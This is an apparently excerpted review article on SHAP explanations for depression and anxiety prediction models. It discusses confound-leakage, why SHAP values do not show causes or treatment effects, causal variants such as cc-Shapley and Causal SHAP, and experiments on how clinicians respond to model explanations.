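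Residualization needs testing before anyone applies it to trees, because it can put the depression score back into the feature. Suppose the fitted line predicts an anxiety score of 32 + 0.61 × the depression score, and both questionnaires give whole numbers. A depression score of 20 predicts an anxiety score of 44.2, so every student with that score has a residual 0.8 above a whole number. For a depression score of 21, every residual is 0.19 above a whole number. Trees with many closely spaced thresholds can use these decimals, although a linear model can't.

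*Confound-leakage* (Hamdan, Love and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this with a random feature and a random outcome. The researchers residualized the feature against the outcome, which should have left nothing to learn. A decision tree learned nothing from the unrounded feature, but with rounded values its R² rose from −0.08 to 0.70.

They also found signs of leakage in clinical data. A random forest used speech features from 126 people to identify attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), with an AUC of 0.71. After the researchers residualized the features against a depression score, the AUC rose to 0.91. When they first shuffled the features, which removed any information about ADHD, and then residualized them, the AUC was still 0.84.

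A tree-based audit could therefore show little or no fall in performance, leading researchers to conclude wrongly that the suspect feature doesn't restate the diagnosis. Repeating the audit with shuffled features, as Hamdan and colleagues did, would help reveal this error. Researchers would also need to check for curved relationships, which a linear adjustment doesn't remove and tree-based models can still use.

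### What a clinician learns when anxiety or stress ranks first

In *Interpretable Machine Learning Framework for Early Depression Detection Using Socio-Demographic Features*, Sabouri, Moustati and colleagues (2025) predicted whether people were depressed according to a checklist. In the SHAP results for their best model, a logistic regression, "feels anxiety" ranked first. Insomnia and suicidal thoughts, both symptoms of depression, were also among the features. Sabouri and colleagues call the insights from this ranking actionable. But a clinician who knows that a patient is anxious, can't sleep and thinks about suicide already has good reason to assess her for depression, and the ranking doesn't explain why she has these symptoms.

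Such a model may not save any time either. Li and colleagues suggest screening for anxiety with five other questionnaires, which take 10 to 15 minutes. A clinician could instead ask the seven GAD-7 questions and directly measure the outcome the model predicts. The researchers raise this objection and reply that their model can distinguish anxiety driven by insomnia from anxiety driven by depressive symptoms. They didn't test that claim, and a high SHAP value for insomnia isn't enough to support it.

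A top-ranked feature called "stress" need not overlap with the outcome in the same way. Kudagamage and Hayama (2025), in *Practical Evaluation of Mental Health Risk Prediction in University Students*, gave 40 students a Garmin watch for a week. They trained a random forest to identify those with a score of 10 or more on the PHQ-9 or GAD-7, and it was right 73% of the time. The watch's stress level ranked far above every other feature. The watch calculates this number from heart data, not from the student's answers, so its correlation of 0.56 with the PHQ-9 can't come simply from repeating a questionnaire item.

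This ranking gives a clinician some information that the questionnaires don't contain, although 40 students are too few to make the order of the features reliable. The students filled in the questionnaires at the start of the week they wore the watch, and the questions covered the previous two weeks. Any high stress reading therefore came after the symptoms the model was predicting.

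## Does a SHAP value show what causes the condition or what would help?

A SHAP value on its own shows neither. Anna, the invented 61-year-old patient, got +7 percentage points for sleeping five hours a night. Her doctor could take that number as the answer to any of three questions:

- What moved the model's output? Anna's short sleep raised her predicted risk by 7 points.
- What is associated with depression? Short sleepers may be depressed more often than other people, for whatever reason.
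- What would happen if Anna changed? Her risk might fall, stay the same or rise if she slept for seven hours.

The SHAP value describes the model's output. Researchers can check the association by comparing how often short and longer sleepers are depressed. The effect of sleeping longer is harder to establish, because it is the difference between Anna's future with longer sleep and her future without it, and only one will happen.

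Causal researchers write "do" to show that a value is set rather than just observed. P(depressed | sleep = 7) is the rate of depression among people who happen to sleep seven hours. P(depressed | do(sleep = 7)) is what the rate would be if something made everyone sleep seven hours. The two rates can differ if people who sleep seven hours are also healthier, richer or less worried than others.

Published studies often draw conclusions about treatment from a model's output without new evidence. *Prediction of Depression in Women With Metabolic Dysfunction-Associated Fatty Liver Disease* describes its SHAP results as pinpointing "modifiable clinical risk factors" that could guide interventions. In its results, a low neutrophil count and a high white blood cell count both raised the predicted risk. Neutrophils are usually the most common white blood cells, so raising the neutrophil count would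 probably raise the white blood cell count too.

In *Explainable Machine Learning in the Prediction of Depression*, a Mediterranean diet raised the predicted risk of depression, and excessive drinking lowered it compared with moderate drinking. Both findings may describe the model correctly, but it would be absurd to advise patients to avoid a Mediterranean diet or to drink excessively instead of moderately.

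### What "interventional" SHAP changes

The intervention in interventional SHAP is an edit to the patient's record, not a change in the patient. If Anna slept two hours longer, her pain, activity and life satisfaction might change too, and the model may use all of these. How she got the extra sleep would also matter, because a sleeping pill, better pain relief and giving up an early shift could each add two hours but affect her mood differently. In the record, all three would appear as the same change from 5 to 7 hours.

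Günther and colleagues say people often wrongly assume that interventional SHAP gives insight into real-world statistical or causal relationships. The doctor in their example uses SHAP only to decide whether to trust a model's output. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, attributions become causal only under assumptions about how the data arose, which researchers rarely state and which are even more rarely true.

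### How a predictor can mislead about treatment

Chronic pain can both disturb sleep and lead to depression, which makes it a confounder, or common cause of the feature and the outcome. Suppose half of a clinic's patients have chronic pain. Depression affects 30% of these patients and 10% of the others, regardless of how well they sleep. Three-quarters of the patients in pain sleep badly, as do a quarter of the others. So 25% of poor sleepers and 15% of good sleepers are depressed. A model that uses only sleep gives poor sleep a SHAP value of +5 percentage points, although better sleep would not prevent any cases of depression.

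If the researchers add pain to the model and the model fits well, the interventional SHAP value of sleep falls to zero. But no version of SHAP can show that sleep's value came from its correlation with pain if nobody recorded pain.

Measuring the confounders is not always enough either. Dillon, LaRiviere, Lundberg and colleagues show this in *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, an article in SHAP's own documentation. They simulated 10,000 customers of a subscription service and used XGBoost to predict who would renew. Advertising had no effect on renewals, but the company spent more of it on frequent users and after recent upgrades, and both frequent use and recent upgrades affected renewals. The model had all three features but still relied on advertising, because advertising spending combined information about the two real causes in a single feature.

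Depression can also cause the feature. People who become depressed may stop phoning their friends, so a model that detects current depression can learn to predict a higher risk for people who make few calls. Encouraging a patient to phone more might help or might do nothing, and the SHAP value would be the same either way. Reverse causation could also explain the Mediterranean diet result, if people who already felt unwell had started to eat better.

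A real cause can have a SHAP value of zero if the model also includes one of its effects. Suppose losing a job causes depression only by causing money worries. A model with both features can predict equally well from money worries alone, and if it does, job loss gets an interventional SHAP value of zero. A clinician might wrongly conclude that help with finding work is pointless. This problem is called mediation, and Dillon and colleagues found a milder case in their simulation. Sales calls increased renewals partly by leading to further contact with the customer, and the SHAP values attributed most of the effect to that contact. When they trained a model on sales calls alone, its SHAP values came closer to the true effect.

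### Treatment as a marker of severity

Doctors prescribe antidepressants to people they expect to become or stay ill, so taking one can raise a patient's predicted risk even if the drug works. Take 1,000 invented patients who have recovered from depression:

| History | Antidepressant | Patients | Relapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | Yes | 300 | 120 (40%) |
| Severe | No | 100 | 60 (60%) |
| Mild | Yes | 100 | 10 (10%) |
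| Mild | No | 500 | 75 (15%) |

Overall, 32.5% of the patients on an antidepressant relapsed, compared with 22.5% of the others. If a model uses only this feature, its SHAP value for a patient on an antidepressant is +6 percentage points. But patients on the drug relapsed less often both among those with a severe history and among those without one. If the drug caused this difference, stopping it would raise the relapse risk for a patient with a severe history from 40% to 60%.

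Adding the patient's history to the model would reverse the sign in this example. In real records, severity is hard to capture fully, and the prescription may reflect something the doctor noticed but didn't write down.

Several clinical models seem to use the care a patient receives as a sign of risk. In *Analysis and Prediction of Relapse Risk Factors in Community-Dwelling Individuals With Schizophrenia*, more follow-up visits generally went with a higher predicted risk of relapse. A specialist's recommendation of medication adherence training was the second most important feature, with almost 20% of the total importance. The likely reason is that staff pay more attention to patients they are worried about. Cutting visits because of the SHAP plot would be dangerous. In *AI Models for Suicide Risk Prediction in Adult Patients*, the antipsychotic olanzapine and the sedative lorazepam were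 among the most influential features, but their influence on the prediction doesn't show whether either drug changes the risk of suicide.

A model trained on ordinary records could easily learn that patients who take esketamine are at high risk, because the drug is used for depression that has resisted other drugs. Stopping esketamine because of that association could lead to relapses. *Intranasal esketamine plus oral antidepressant for treatment-resistant depression* reviews two trials with 899 patients who had improved on esketamine nasal spray and an antidepressant. All of them kept taking the antidepressant, but some were randomly switched to a placebo spray. In one trial, 44.0% of those who switched relapsed, compared with 25.9% of those who stayed on esketamine. In the other, the figures were 39.5% and 22.1%.

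### How an irrelevant feature gets a negative value

A feature can also get a large SHAP value when it neither affects the outcome nor has any association with it. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, demonstrate this with a patient who eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. Their simulated glucose reading is

$$G = 85 + 0.4\,C + 40\,Y + U$$

C is the grams of carbohydrate in the breakfast, which average 60. Y is 1 for the 15% of people with diabetes and 0 for everyone else. U is random noise with a standard deviation of 10. Breakfast and diabetes are unrelated, but both raise glucose, which makes glucose a collider, a variable with two causes.

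Suppose a patient has a reading of 135 after eating 100 grams of carbohydrate. After such a breakfast, the expected reading is 125 without diabetes and 165 with it, so this patient probably doesn't have diabetes. The equation implies these probabilities:

| What is known | Probability of diabetes |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 15% |
| Breakfast | 15% |
| Glucose | 36.9% |
| Both | 0.3% |

Learning about the breakfast before the glucose reading doesn't change the probability of diabetes, but learning about it afterward lowers the probability by 36.6 percentage points. The breakfast's conditional Shapley value is the average of these changes, −18.3 points. The glucose reading's value is +3.6 points, the average of +21.9 when it is learned first and −14.7 when it is learned second. A reader might think that large breakfasts protect against diabetes, when the breakfast only helps to explain the high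 glucose reading.

Interventional SHAP would also give the breakfast a negative value, because a well-fitted model's output falls if someone enters a larger breakfast without changing the glucose reading. The output should fall, because what the reading indicates depends on the size of the breakfast.

In a model that detects depression from sleep, a feature for night-time noise could get a negative SHAP value even though noise doesn't protect anyone from depression. This could happen because a patient's short sleep is weaker evidence of depression if building work next door is keeping her awake.

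### What cc-Shapley does with a causal graph

A causal graph is a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect. cc-Shapley (short for "causal context Shapley") uses it to change how the other features enter the calculation. The contribution of feature X to a group S of other features becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X, \mathrm{do}(S)] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid \mathrm{do}(S)]$$

The calculation now treats the features in S as if someone had set their values from outside, rather than as observations, so it removes the arrows that lead into them.

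For breakfast, S is either empty or contains glucose. If someone sets the glucose level, it no longer depends on breakfast or diabetes, so it can't create a link between them, and breakfast gets a value of zero. The value for glucose stays at +3.6 because no arrow leads into breakfast, so setting breakfast has the same effect as observing it.

The drawback is that the values no longer add up to the prediction. In this example they sum to +3.6 points, although the patient's probability of diabetes is 14.7 points below average. A waterfall plot therefore couldn't show them.

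Martin and Haufe tested the idea on 3,000 simulated systems with eight features each. They measured how one feature's estimated link to the outcome changed when they accounted for a second feature. When the second feature was mostly a collider, ordinary adjustment usually changed the estimate a lot, while the causal version left it almost unchanged. In a simulation where a high body mass index raised the risk of diabetes, ordinary Shapley gave a high index a negative value, while cc-Shapley gave it a positive one.

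Their one test on real data used measurements of eight proteins and a published graph of how the proteins affect each other. cc-Shapley values matched each protein's individual relationship with the target more closely than ordinary Shapley values did. But nobody knows the correct attributions for these data, and the researchers calculated the values on 10,000 records simulated from a model built on the assumption that the graph was correct.

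Even with a correct graph, a cc-Shapley value isn't a treatment effect. Glucose gets a positive value because it is a sign of diabetes, but in this graph lowering it would not remove the disease. do-Shapley, an earlier method by Jung and colleagues, gives both features zero in this example because neither causes diabetes. Heskes and colleagues' "causal Shapley values" give large breakfasts a negative value again. So a method with "causal" in its name may not show what would help.

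### What Causal SHAP does, and where the graph comes from

cc-Shapley needs someone to supply the graph or find it separately. Ng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal SHAP*, include that search in their method:

1. The PC algorithm starts with a link between every pair of variables. It removes the link if the two are independent once other variables are taken into account, then works out the direction of as many arrows as it can.
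2. A second algorithm, IDA, estimates the strength of each arrow. Multiplying the strengths along a path and adding up the paths gives a feature's total effect on the outcome.
3. The Shapley calculation fills in unknown features according to the graph and multiplies each feature's contribution by its share of the total effects.
4. A final step rescales the values so that they add up to the difference between the prediction and the base value.

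In one simulation, smoking and stress raised both coffee drinking and the risk of lung cancer, but coffee had no effect on cancer. Kernel SHAP, a general-purpose version of SHAP, gave coffee an attribution of 1.95, while Causal SHAP gave it zero. In a second simulation, sleep duration affected heart disease only through body mass index. Kernel SHAP gave sleep 0.32 and Causal SHAP gave it 2.24, closer to the researchers' reference value of 3.64. Causal SHAP gave zero to a mental-health score that was only a consequence of body mass index.

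The results on real data are much less convincing. The researchers added features to a model in order of importance and measured how well it predicted. For irritable bowel syndrome, the AUC was 0.859 with Causal SHAP and 0.855 with Kernel SHAP. For colorectal cancer, both were about 0.63. These differences are far smaller than the variation between runs. Also, a feature that predicts well raises the AUC whether or not it causes the disease.

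Causal SHAP can also hide what the model does. Coffee's value under Kernel SHAP suggests that the lung cancer model used coffee, which a clinician checking the model for errors would want to know. Causal SHAP sets that value to zero and divides the whole prediction among the other features.

Both methods depend on the accuracy of their causal graph. Suppose a survey measures sleep and depression once and finds a correlation. An arrow from sleep to depression fits the data as well as an arrow from depression to sleep. Causal SHAP can give sleep a large value if the graph uses the first arrow, but gives it zero if the graph uses the second. Measuring more variables sometimes settles the direction, but an unmeasured common cause, such as pain, can lead the algorithm that infers the graph to draw a wrong arrow.

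Both methods also assume a graph without loops, but depression may worsen sleep, and bad sleep may then worsen depression. To represent this, researchers would need to measure both repeatedly and use a separate variable for each measurement, which a single survey doesn't allow.

### What a one-year follow-up added

Jie, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Depressive Symptoms From Cross‐Sectional and Longitudinal Data*, checked a SHAP ranking against later symptoms. They used XGBoost to predict the depression scores of 18,024 students at a Chinese university from eight questionnaire measures taken at the same time. A year later, 6,129 students from the youngest year group answered again.

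The researchers analysed the follow-up with a cross-lagged model. It estimates whether a factor at the start predicts depression a year later, beyond what the student's first depression score already predicts. These are four of the eight factors:

| Factor | SHAP rank | Mean absolute SHAP | Link to depression a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroticism | 1 | 1.681 | 0.236 (P < 0.001) |
| Academic stress | 2 | 0.957 | −0.001 (P = 0.973) |
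| Feeling supported | 3 | 0.908 | −0.082 (P = 0.024) |
| Making use of support | 4 | 0.823 | −0.088 (P = 0.084) |

Academic stress ranked second by SHAP but added nothing to the prediction of later symptoms. None of the other four kinds of negative life event had a statistically significant link to later symptoms either. The follow-up is therefore a reason not to treat the SHAP ranking as a list of causes, and it makes neuroticism and a lack of support more interesting than stress as possible causes.

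This result doesn't show that academic stress is harmless. The stress questionnaire covered the previous 12 months, so the first depression score may already have included any effect of stress. The model adjusts for that score, which removes this effect and leaves only what stress does later. An exam period could make students depressed for a month without affecting their depression scores a year later.

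The link with neuroticism could also have other explanations. One item in the neuroticism questionnaire is about fluctuations in mood, which overlaps with depression. Childhood trauma or inherited risk could raise both neuroticism and later depression, and the cross-lagged model included neither. With only two waves of data, the model also can't separate lasting differences between students from changes within each student. The published results cover only the paths from the factors to later depression, so they don't show whether depression also made students more neurotic or less supported.

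Jie and colleagues recommend prioritizing interventions that make students feel more supported. Their study didn't try to change anyone's support. The estimate for making use of support was about the same size as the one for feeling supported, though less precise, so a trial could reasonably test either.

### From a SHAP plot to a test

The strongest argument for using SHAP in causal research is that it can suggest hypotheses. A boosted model can search hundreds of features for thresholds and combinations that nobody thought to specify. If the SHAP values for sleep rise sharply below six hours, but only in inactive people, that pattern can help researchers decide whom to recruit for a study and what to offer them. The pattern doesn't have to prove causation to be worth testing. *Construction of an interpretable prediction model for poor functional outcome*, a study of stroke patients, describes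 its SHAP findings as "hypothesis-generating".

SHAP values sometimes match real effects. In the simulation by Dillon and colleagues, they closely matched the economy's effect on renewals because the economy was unrelated to the other features and to anything unmeasured. Randomly assigned treatments are also independent in this way, but behaviours rarely are.

I think this case holds if researchers remember that the ranking can miss causes. The job loss example shows that a low rank is no reason to drop a possible cause. Plausible results also need as much testing as strange ones. Dillon and colleagues point out that nobody would add bugs to a product because customers who report bugs renew more often, but a company could easily spend more on advertising because of an equally misleading plot.

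The next step is to name a specific intervention, such as a course of therapy for insomnia, rather than just "more sleep". Researchers could recruit people who sleep badly but aren't depressed, offer the therapy to a random half, and count new depressive episodes in both groups. Randomisation makes the groups similar on average, even in characteristics that nobody measured.

A trial can test the effect of stopping a treatment in the same way. *Do antidepressants change our interpretations of facial emotions?* describes the design of one such trial, ANTLER, in 478 patients who had taken an antidepressant for more than two years and felt well enough to consider stopping. The trial randomly assigned them to continue the drug or taper to a placebo, so the severity of their illness did not determine who stopped.

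When a trial isn't possible, researchers can design an observational study to mimic the one they would have run. This is called target-trial emulation, and *From virtual pregnancy to digital twin obstetrics* lists it among the causal approaches needed for predictive models to support treatment choices. Researchers first write down who would be eligible, which treatments they would compare, when follow-up would start and which outcome they would count. They then look for patients in existing records who fit that plan, and adjust for the reasons some of them got the treatment and others didn't.

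Double machine learning is one way to make the adjustment. One model predicts the treatment from the measured confounders, and another predicts the outcome from the same confounders. Researchers then test whether the unexplained part of the treatment predicts the unexplained part of the outcome. In the subscription example, the test correctly found no evidence that advertising affected renewals (P = 0.85).

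The method failed for discounts, estimating that they had a large negative effect on renewals when they actually increased renewals slightly. Sales staff had offered larger discounts to customers who seemed less interested, and the data didn't include the customers' interest. Doctors similarly prescribe more to patients who seem more ill, so a study of antidepressants could go wrong in the same way if the records leave out part of what made the doctor prescribe.

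Treatment rules can sometimes help with such unmeasured differences. Suppose a clinic offers therapy to everyone who scores 10 or more on the PHQ-9. Patients who score 9 are probably similar in most other ways to those who score 10, so a jump in later outcomes at the cut-off would be evidence that the therapy has an effect. The comparison works only if staff follow the rule and don't raise scores so that patients they are worried about qualify.

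## What do clinicians do when they are shown SHAP explanations?

Clinicians tend to like SHAP plots, and in one experiment they followed a system's advice more closely when a SHAP plot came with it. There is much less evidence that SHAP helps them make better decisions. Most of the research comes from outside mental health, and some of the most relevant experiments used other kinds of explanation.

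### Liking, understanding, following and deciding better

When researchers write that an explanation improves "trust" or "acceptance", they may mean any of four outcomes. Take the doctor who sees Anna's predicted risk of 41% and its SHAP values:

| Outcome | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Liking | Ask the doctor whether the plot is clear and useful. |
| Understanding | Ask what "+7 for short sleep" means, and check the answer. |
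| Following | Ask for the doctor's own estimate of Anna's risk before and after the advice. |
| Deciding better | Compare the doctor's decisions with the right ones, including for patients the model gets wrong. |

These outcomes do not always improve together. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports better accuracy in its title, but health professionals reported less trust when they saw feature contributions than when they saw the Centor score, a simple checklist. In *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery*, five clinicians rated SHAP explanations favourably, but the researchers warn against taking this as evidence of clinical benefit.

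The usual measure of following is the weight of advice. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, give the formula:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{initial estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{initial estimate}}$$

The weight of advice is 0 when the clinician ignores the advice and 1 when the clinician adopts it completely. If Anna's doctor first estimates her risk at 21% and moves to 31% after seeing the model's 41%, the weight of advice is 0.5. This doesn't show whether the doctor's estimate became more accurate, because the formula doesn't include the right answer.

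### The blood-product experiment

*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision* (*npj Digital Medicine*, 2025) is the most direct test of how clinicians respond to SHAP explanations. In the study, 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before operations read vignettes (short descriptions of patients) and made a decision before and after seeing advice from a decision support system.

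The advice came in three versions, with six vignettes for each: the result alone, the result with SHAP, and the result with SHAP and a clinical explanation. The researchers counterbalanced the order, so practice or tiredness shouldn't have favoured any version.

| Average score | Result only | With SHAP | With SHAP and clinical explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of advice | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
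| Trust | 25.7 | 28.9 | 31.0 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 18.6 | 27.0 | 31.9 |
| Usability (0 to 100) | 60.3 | 68.5 | 72.7 |

(The first three rows combine the averages published for subgroups of clinicians.)

Adding the clinical explanation increased the weight of advice about as much as adding SHAP had. Because the clinical explanation always appeared with SHAP, the experiment can't show whether it would have worked as well alone. Low satisfaction with the first version was to be expected, since that version included no explanation.

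The effect also varied between departments. SHAP raised the weight of advice from 0.43 to 0.69 among emergency clinicians, but only from 0.48 to 0.50 in surgical departments, where the differences among the three versions could easily be due to chance.

The experiment compared three ways of presenting advice but didn't vary whether the advice was right. So all four scores could have risen in the same way if the clinicians had moved towards a harmful recommendation. Their agreement with the statement "I felt very confident using the system" rose from 2.75 to 3.30 on a five-point scale with SHAP, but that doesn't show they had better reason to be confident.

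Other experiments found that explanations did not make clinicians trust a model more or follow its advice more often. In *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, explanations did not significantly change how satisfied clinicians were with a model, how much they trusted it or how well they felt they understood it. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (Rago, Palfi and colleagues, 2024) describes a study of British general practitioners who used QCancer, an algorithm that estimates cancer risk. A chart showing the weight of each feature did not increase their trust in the algorithm or their use of its advice. The paper also cites an experiment with intensive-care doctors, *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), in which a feature-based explanation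 had no benefit over the prediction alone.

### Popular plots with unfamiliar numbers

Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, interviewed 15 German cardiovascular professionals about a prototype that warns of worsening heart failure. They all saw the same patient's prediction explained with a SHAP chart, a list of small changes in blood values that would alter the prediction, and a rule of the form "if these values are in this range, the model predicts this".

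Twelve of the 15 ranked SHAP first, mostly because the bars and colours gave a quick overview. But seven were confused at some point about what the values meant, even though the interviewers had briefly introduced each explanation. One cardiologist said, "I don't know what a SHAP value is." Most found the chart intuitive once someone had explained it.

Clinicians can find a SHAP chart intuitive and still misread it. When interviewers asked what the explanations showed about the prediction's accuracy, nine participants made positive comments about SHAP, although SHAP values contain no information about accuracy. One cardiologist would have used the chart when deciding on medication doses, but that requires knowledge of treatment effects, which SHAP values don't contain either.

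Ten participants also said that the chart agreed with their own clinical assessment. The model was trained on data from only 118 patients, and Haas and colleagues describe the model as inadequate for real clinical use. Most of the experts still thought its explanation looked right, probably because it ranked a well-known marker of heart failure first.

In other studies, clinicians found SHAP harder to read. *Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems* (Van Dort, Engelsma and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 16 studies of health professionals' opinions, seven of which used SHAP. The professionals had difficulty with SHAP plots and wanted short summaries, simple charts and similar features grouped together. One participant in a paediatric intensive-care study objected to the "mental gymnastics" that using a model might require at three in the morning. *A Clinical Decision Support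 System for the Prediction of Quality of Life*, which describes a tool for the nerve disease ALS, concludes that clinicians did not understand SHAP values well enough without a spoken explanation.

These results are compatible. People can prefer SHAP to two less familiar formats and still need help to understand it.

### How often clinicians agree with wrong predictions

In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues, 2025), ten clinicians at a hospital in Pavia, Italy, each reviewed the cases of ten real COVID-19 patients. A model had predicted whether each patient needed a hospital bed or could recover at home. The researchers included wrong predictions on purpose. The clinicians knew that some were wrong, but not which ones.

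For every patient, the clinicians saw a SHAP chart, a small decision tree and a Bayesian network (a diagram of how the features and the outcome depend on each other). They generally rated SHAP as the easiest to understand and the most helpful for making decisions. The two who talked through their reasoning aloud as they worked spent an average of 17 seconds on each SHAP chart and more than 30 on each decision tree.

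On average, the clinicians agreed with 86% of the predictions, although half of the predictions were wrong. Even if they accepted every correct prediction, they also accepted 72% of the wrong ones. Bergomi and colleagues see this as a sign of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system.

The study can't show how much SHAP contributed to this. The clinicians gave one answer per patient after seeing all three explanations, and nobody judged the predictions without explanations. The correct predictions always came first, which may have built trust before the errors began. A prediction counted as wrong if it differed from what the hospital had done during the pandemic, and for some of those patients either decision was probably defensible.

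In this small group, clinicians with more years in practice tended to agree with the predictions more often. Two who had described themselves as sceptical about AI agreed with 90% of the predictions, while the three who were familiar with AI agreed with 70% to 80%.

### Unsafe advice in a simulated intensive-care unit

Supporters of explanations hope that a clinician who sees the reasons for a bad recommendation will notice that something is wrong. Nagendran and colleagues tested this in 2024 by recording where 19 intensive-care doctors looked. The doctors examined a mannequin standing in for a patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. A screen then showed them a safe or unsafe recommendation invented by the researchers, along with four explanations. One explanation showed how important each feature was,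 but none was described as SHAP.

The doctors looked at the screen more when the advice was unsafe, with an average of 962 fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one spot), compared with 704 when it was safe. Nearly all of the extra fixations were on the recommendation itself. Each explanation received about 94 fixations with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, but with only 19 doctors, this difference could be due to chance.

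The doctors resisted some of the unsafe advice, and their final doses of the blood-pressure drug were much further from the recommendation when it was unsafe. But their eye movements didn't suggest that the explanations had alerted them, and the researchers conclude that explanations did not appear to "rescue" the doctors when the advice was unsafe. Every doctor saw all four explanations, so the experiment doesn't show how they would have done without them.

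How much the doctors looked at an explanation was also unrelated to how useful they said it was. A related simulation study, *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, found the same pattern of attention. Doctors in that study stopped unsafe advice more often than safe advice, but not every time, and a colleague persuaded a minority of them to follow an unsafe recommendation.

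### The dermatology study of explanations that mislead

In an experiment published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, which did not use SHAP, explanations made some people's mistakes worse. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, compared a prediction alone with a prediction explained by a heat map of the image, a set of similar images, or a text written by a language model.

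The 623 members of the public in the study tried to tell melanoma, a skin cancer, from harmless moles. The table shows how their accuracy changed, in percentage points, once they saw the AI's answer:

| What they saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Language-model text | +13.4 | −21.1 |

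The text made people follow the AI more, whether or not it was right. In one example, the AI mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma, and the text described the mole's uneven shape as a sign of cancer. A reader without medical training had little chance of spotting the mistake.

The study also included 153 primary care physicians, who had to name the disease in a photograph. Wrong predictions hardly changed their accuracy, but without AI their first answer was right only 11.5% of the time, so they rarely had a correct answer to give up. The researchers take the result as evidence that expertise protects against bad advice, though an easier task might have revealed more harm.

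Their accuracy rose by 25.8 percentage points with the prediction alone and by 17.7 points with the text. Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (MIT News) reports that clinicians did best without an explanation. They did on average, but the difference was not statistically significant, as DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) notes. However, physicians' confidence matched their accuracy more closely when they had read the text.

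### Psychiatrists choosing antidepressants

*How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021) reports a controlled experiment in which 220 American clinicians, 195 of them psychiatrists, chose an antidepressant for invented patients. Each clinician saw five cases without advice and twelve with a recommendation presented as coming from a machine-learning model. The researchers had written the recommendations themselves and made a third of them wrong.

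Some recommendations came with no explanation. Others came with a placebo explanation (only that the advice was based on the patient's diagnostic codes) or with a list of prescribing rules, such as choosing a sedating drug for a patient with insomnia. The feature-based explanation highlighted four facts from the patient's history. It resembles the short list of top features a clinician might see in a SHAP plot, but it wasn't SHAP and had no calculated values.

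Five experts in psychiatric drugs had scored every option from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). Without advice, the clinicians' choices scored 0.357 on average. With advice, they scored:

| Explanation | Correct advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Four features | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Prescribing rules | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Wrong advice shown with the four features lowered the score significantly compared with no advice. This suggests that such an explanation does not protect clinicians from bad advice. It is weaker evidence that the explanation adds to the harm by making the advice more convincing, because the uncertainty ranges for the four kinds of explanation overlap widely and the difference between 0.262 and 0.298 could be due to chance.

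The features also didn't help clinicians use good advice. When a recommendation was correct, clinicians scored about the same with the features as without any explanation. Accepting every recommendation would have produced a score of 0.667, but clinicians averaged 0.356 with the recommendations, almost exactly what they scored without them. Ignoring good advice was therefore as much of a problem as following bad advice. The researchers presented each recommendation as coming from a different model, so clinicians couldn't learn how reliable any one model was.

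Clinicians who knew more about machine learning rated the advice as more useful but followed it less, so usefulness ratings alone would have been a misleading guide to who was using it. Those who were "extremely familiar" with machine learning chose the recommended drug 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those who were "not at all familiar".

Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025) studied trust instead of decisions in *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*. They interviewed five psychologists at a Danish online clinic while each tried a model that suggests whether a patient needs treatment for depression, panic disorder, social phobia or a specific phobia. The screen ranked the features for and against each suggestion and showed the model's uncertainty.

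The psychologists liked this layout because it resembled their own reasoning, but they would rely on the model only for low-risk work, such as screening patients before an interview. One said of an AI tool's idea, "I trust my own interpretation of the idea." The model had learned from treatment choices made by psychologists at the same clinic, which may be why its reasons looked familiar. They could look just as familiar if those choices shared a bias.

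### What may not carry over to mental health

The clinicians who judged SHAP in the blood-product, COVID-19 and heart-failure studies worked outside psychiatry. None of the 16 studies reviewed by Van Dort and colleagues took place in a psychiatric ward or clinic. The two mental-health studies used explanations that look similar to SHAP, but one did not measure decisions and the other used invented advice. How seeing a tree ensemble's SHAP values changes a psychiatrist's decisions must therefore largely be inferred from other fields.

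It is reasonable to apply some findings about other clinicians to psychiatrists. Psychiatrists are probably prone to automation bias too, and there is no obvious reason they would find log-odds easier to read than cardiologists do.

Clinicians may find it harder to check whether an explanation is plausible in mental health than in a field like cardiology. A cardiologist knows whether a high value of a heart-failure marker should raise or lower the predicted risk, and can object if the SHAP chart shows the opposite. Depressed patients may sleep more or less than usual, so a psychiatrist can make sense of a positive SHAP value for either long or short sleep. If almost any explanation seems plausible, checking plausibility does little to help the psychiatrist spot a wrong prediction.

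Mental-health clinicians can also question their patients, which most of these experiments didn't allow because they used written cases. A patient's explanation of why she is sleeping badly may be more informative than the SHAP plot. A plot that prompts a useful question could therefore improve care even if it has no effect in such an experiment, although it could make care worse if it leads the clinician to ask only about the top three features.

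Patients may also read these explanations, for example in an app that monitors mood. In that case, the dermatology results for the public are more relevant than those for physicians, though people who are depressed or anxious might react differently from either group.

### When a language model puts SHAP values into words

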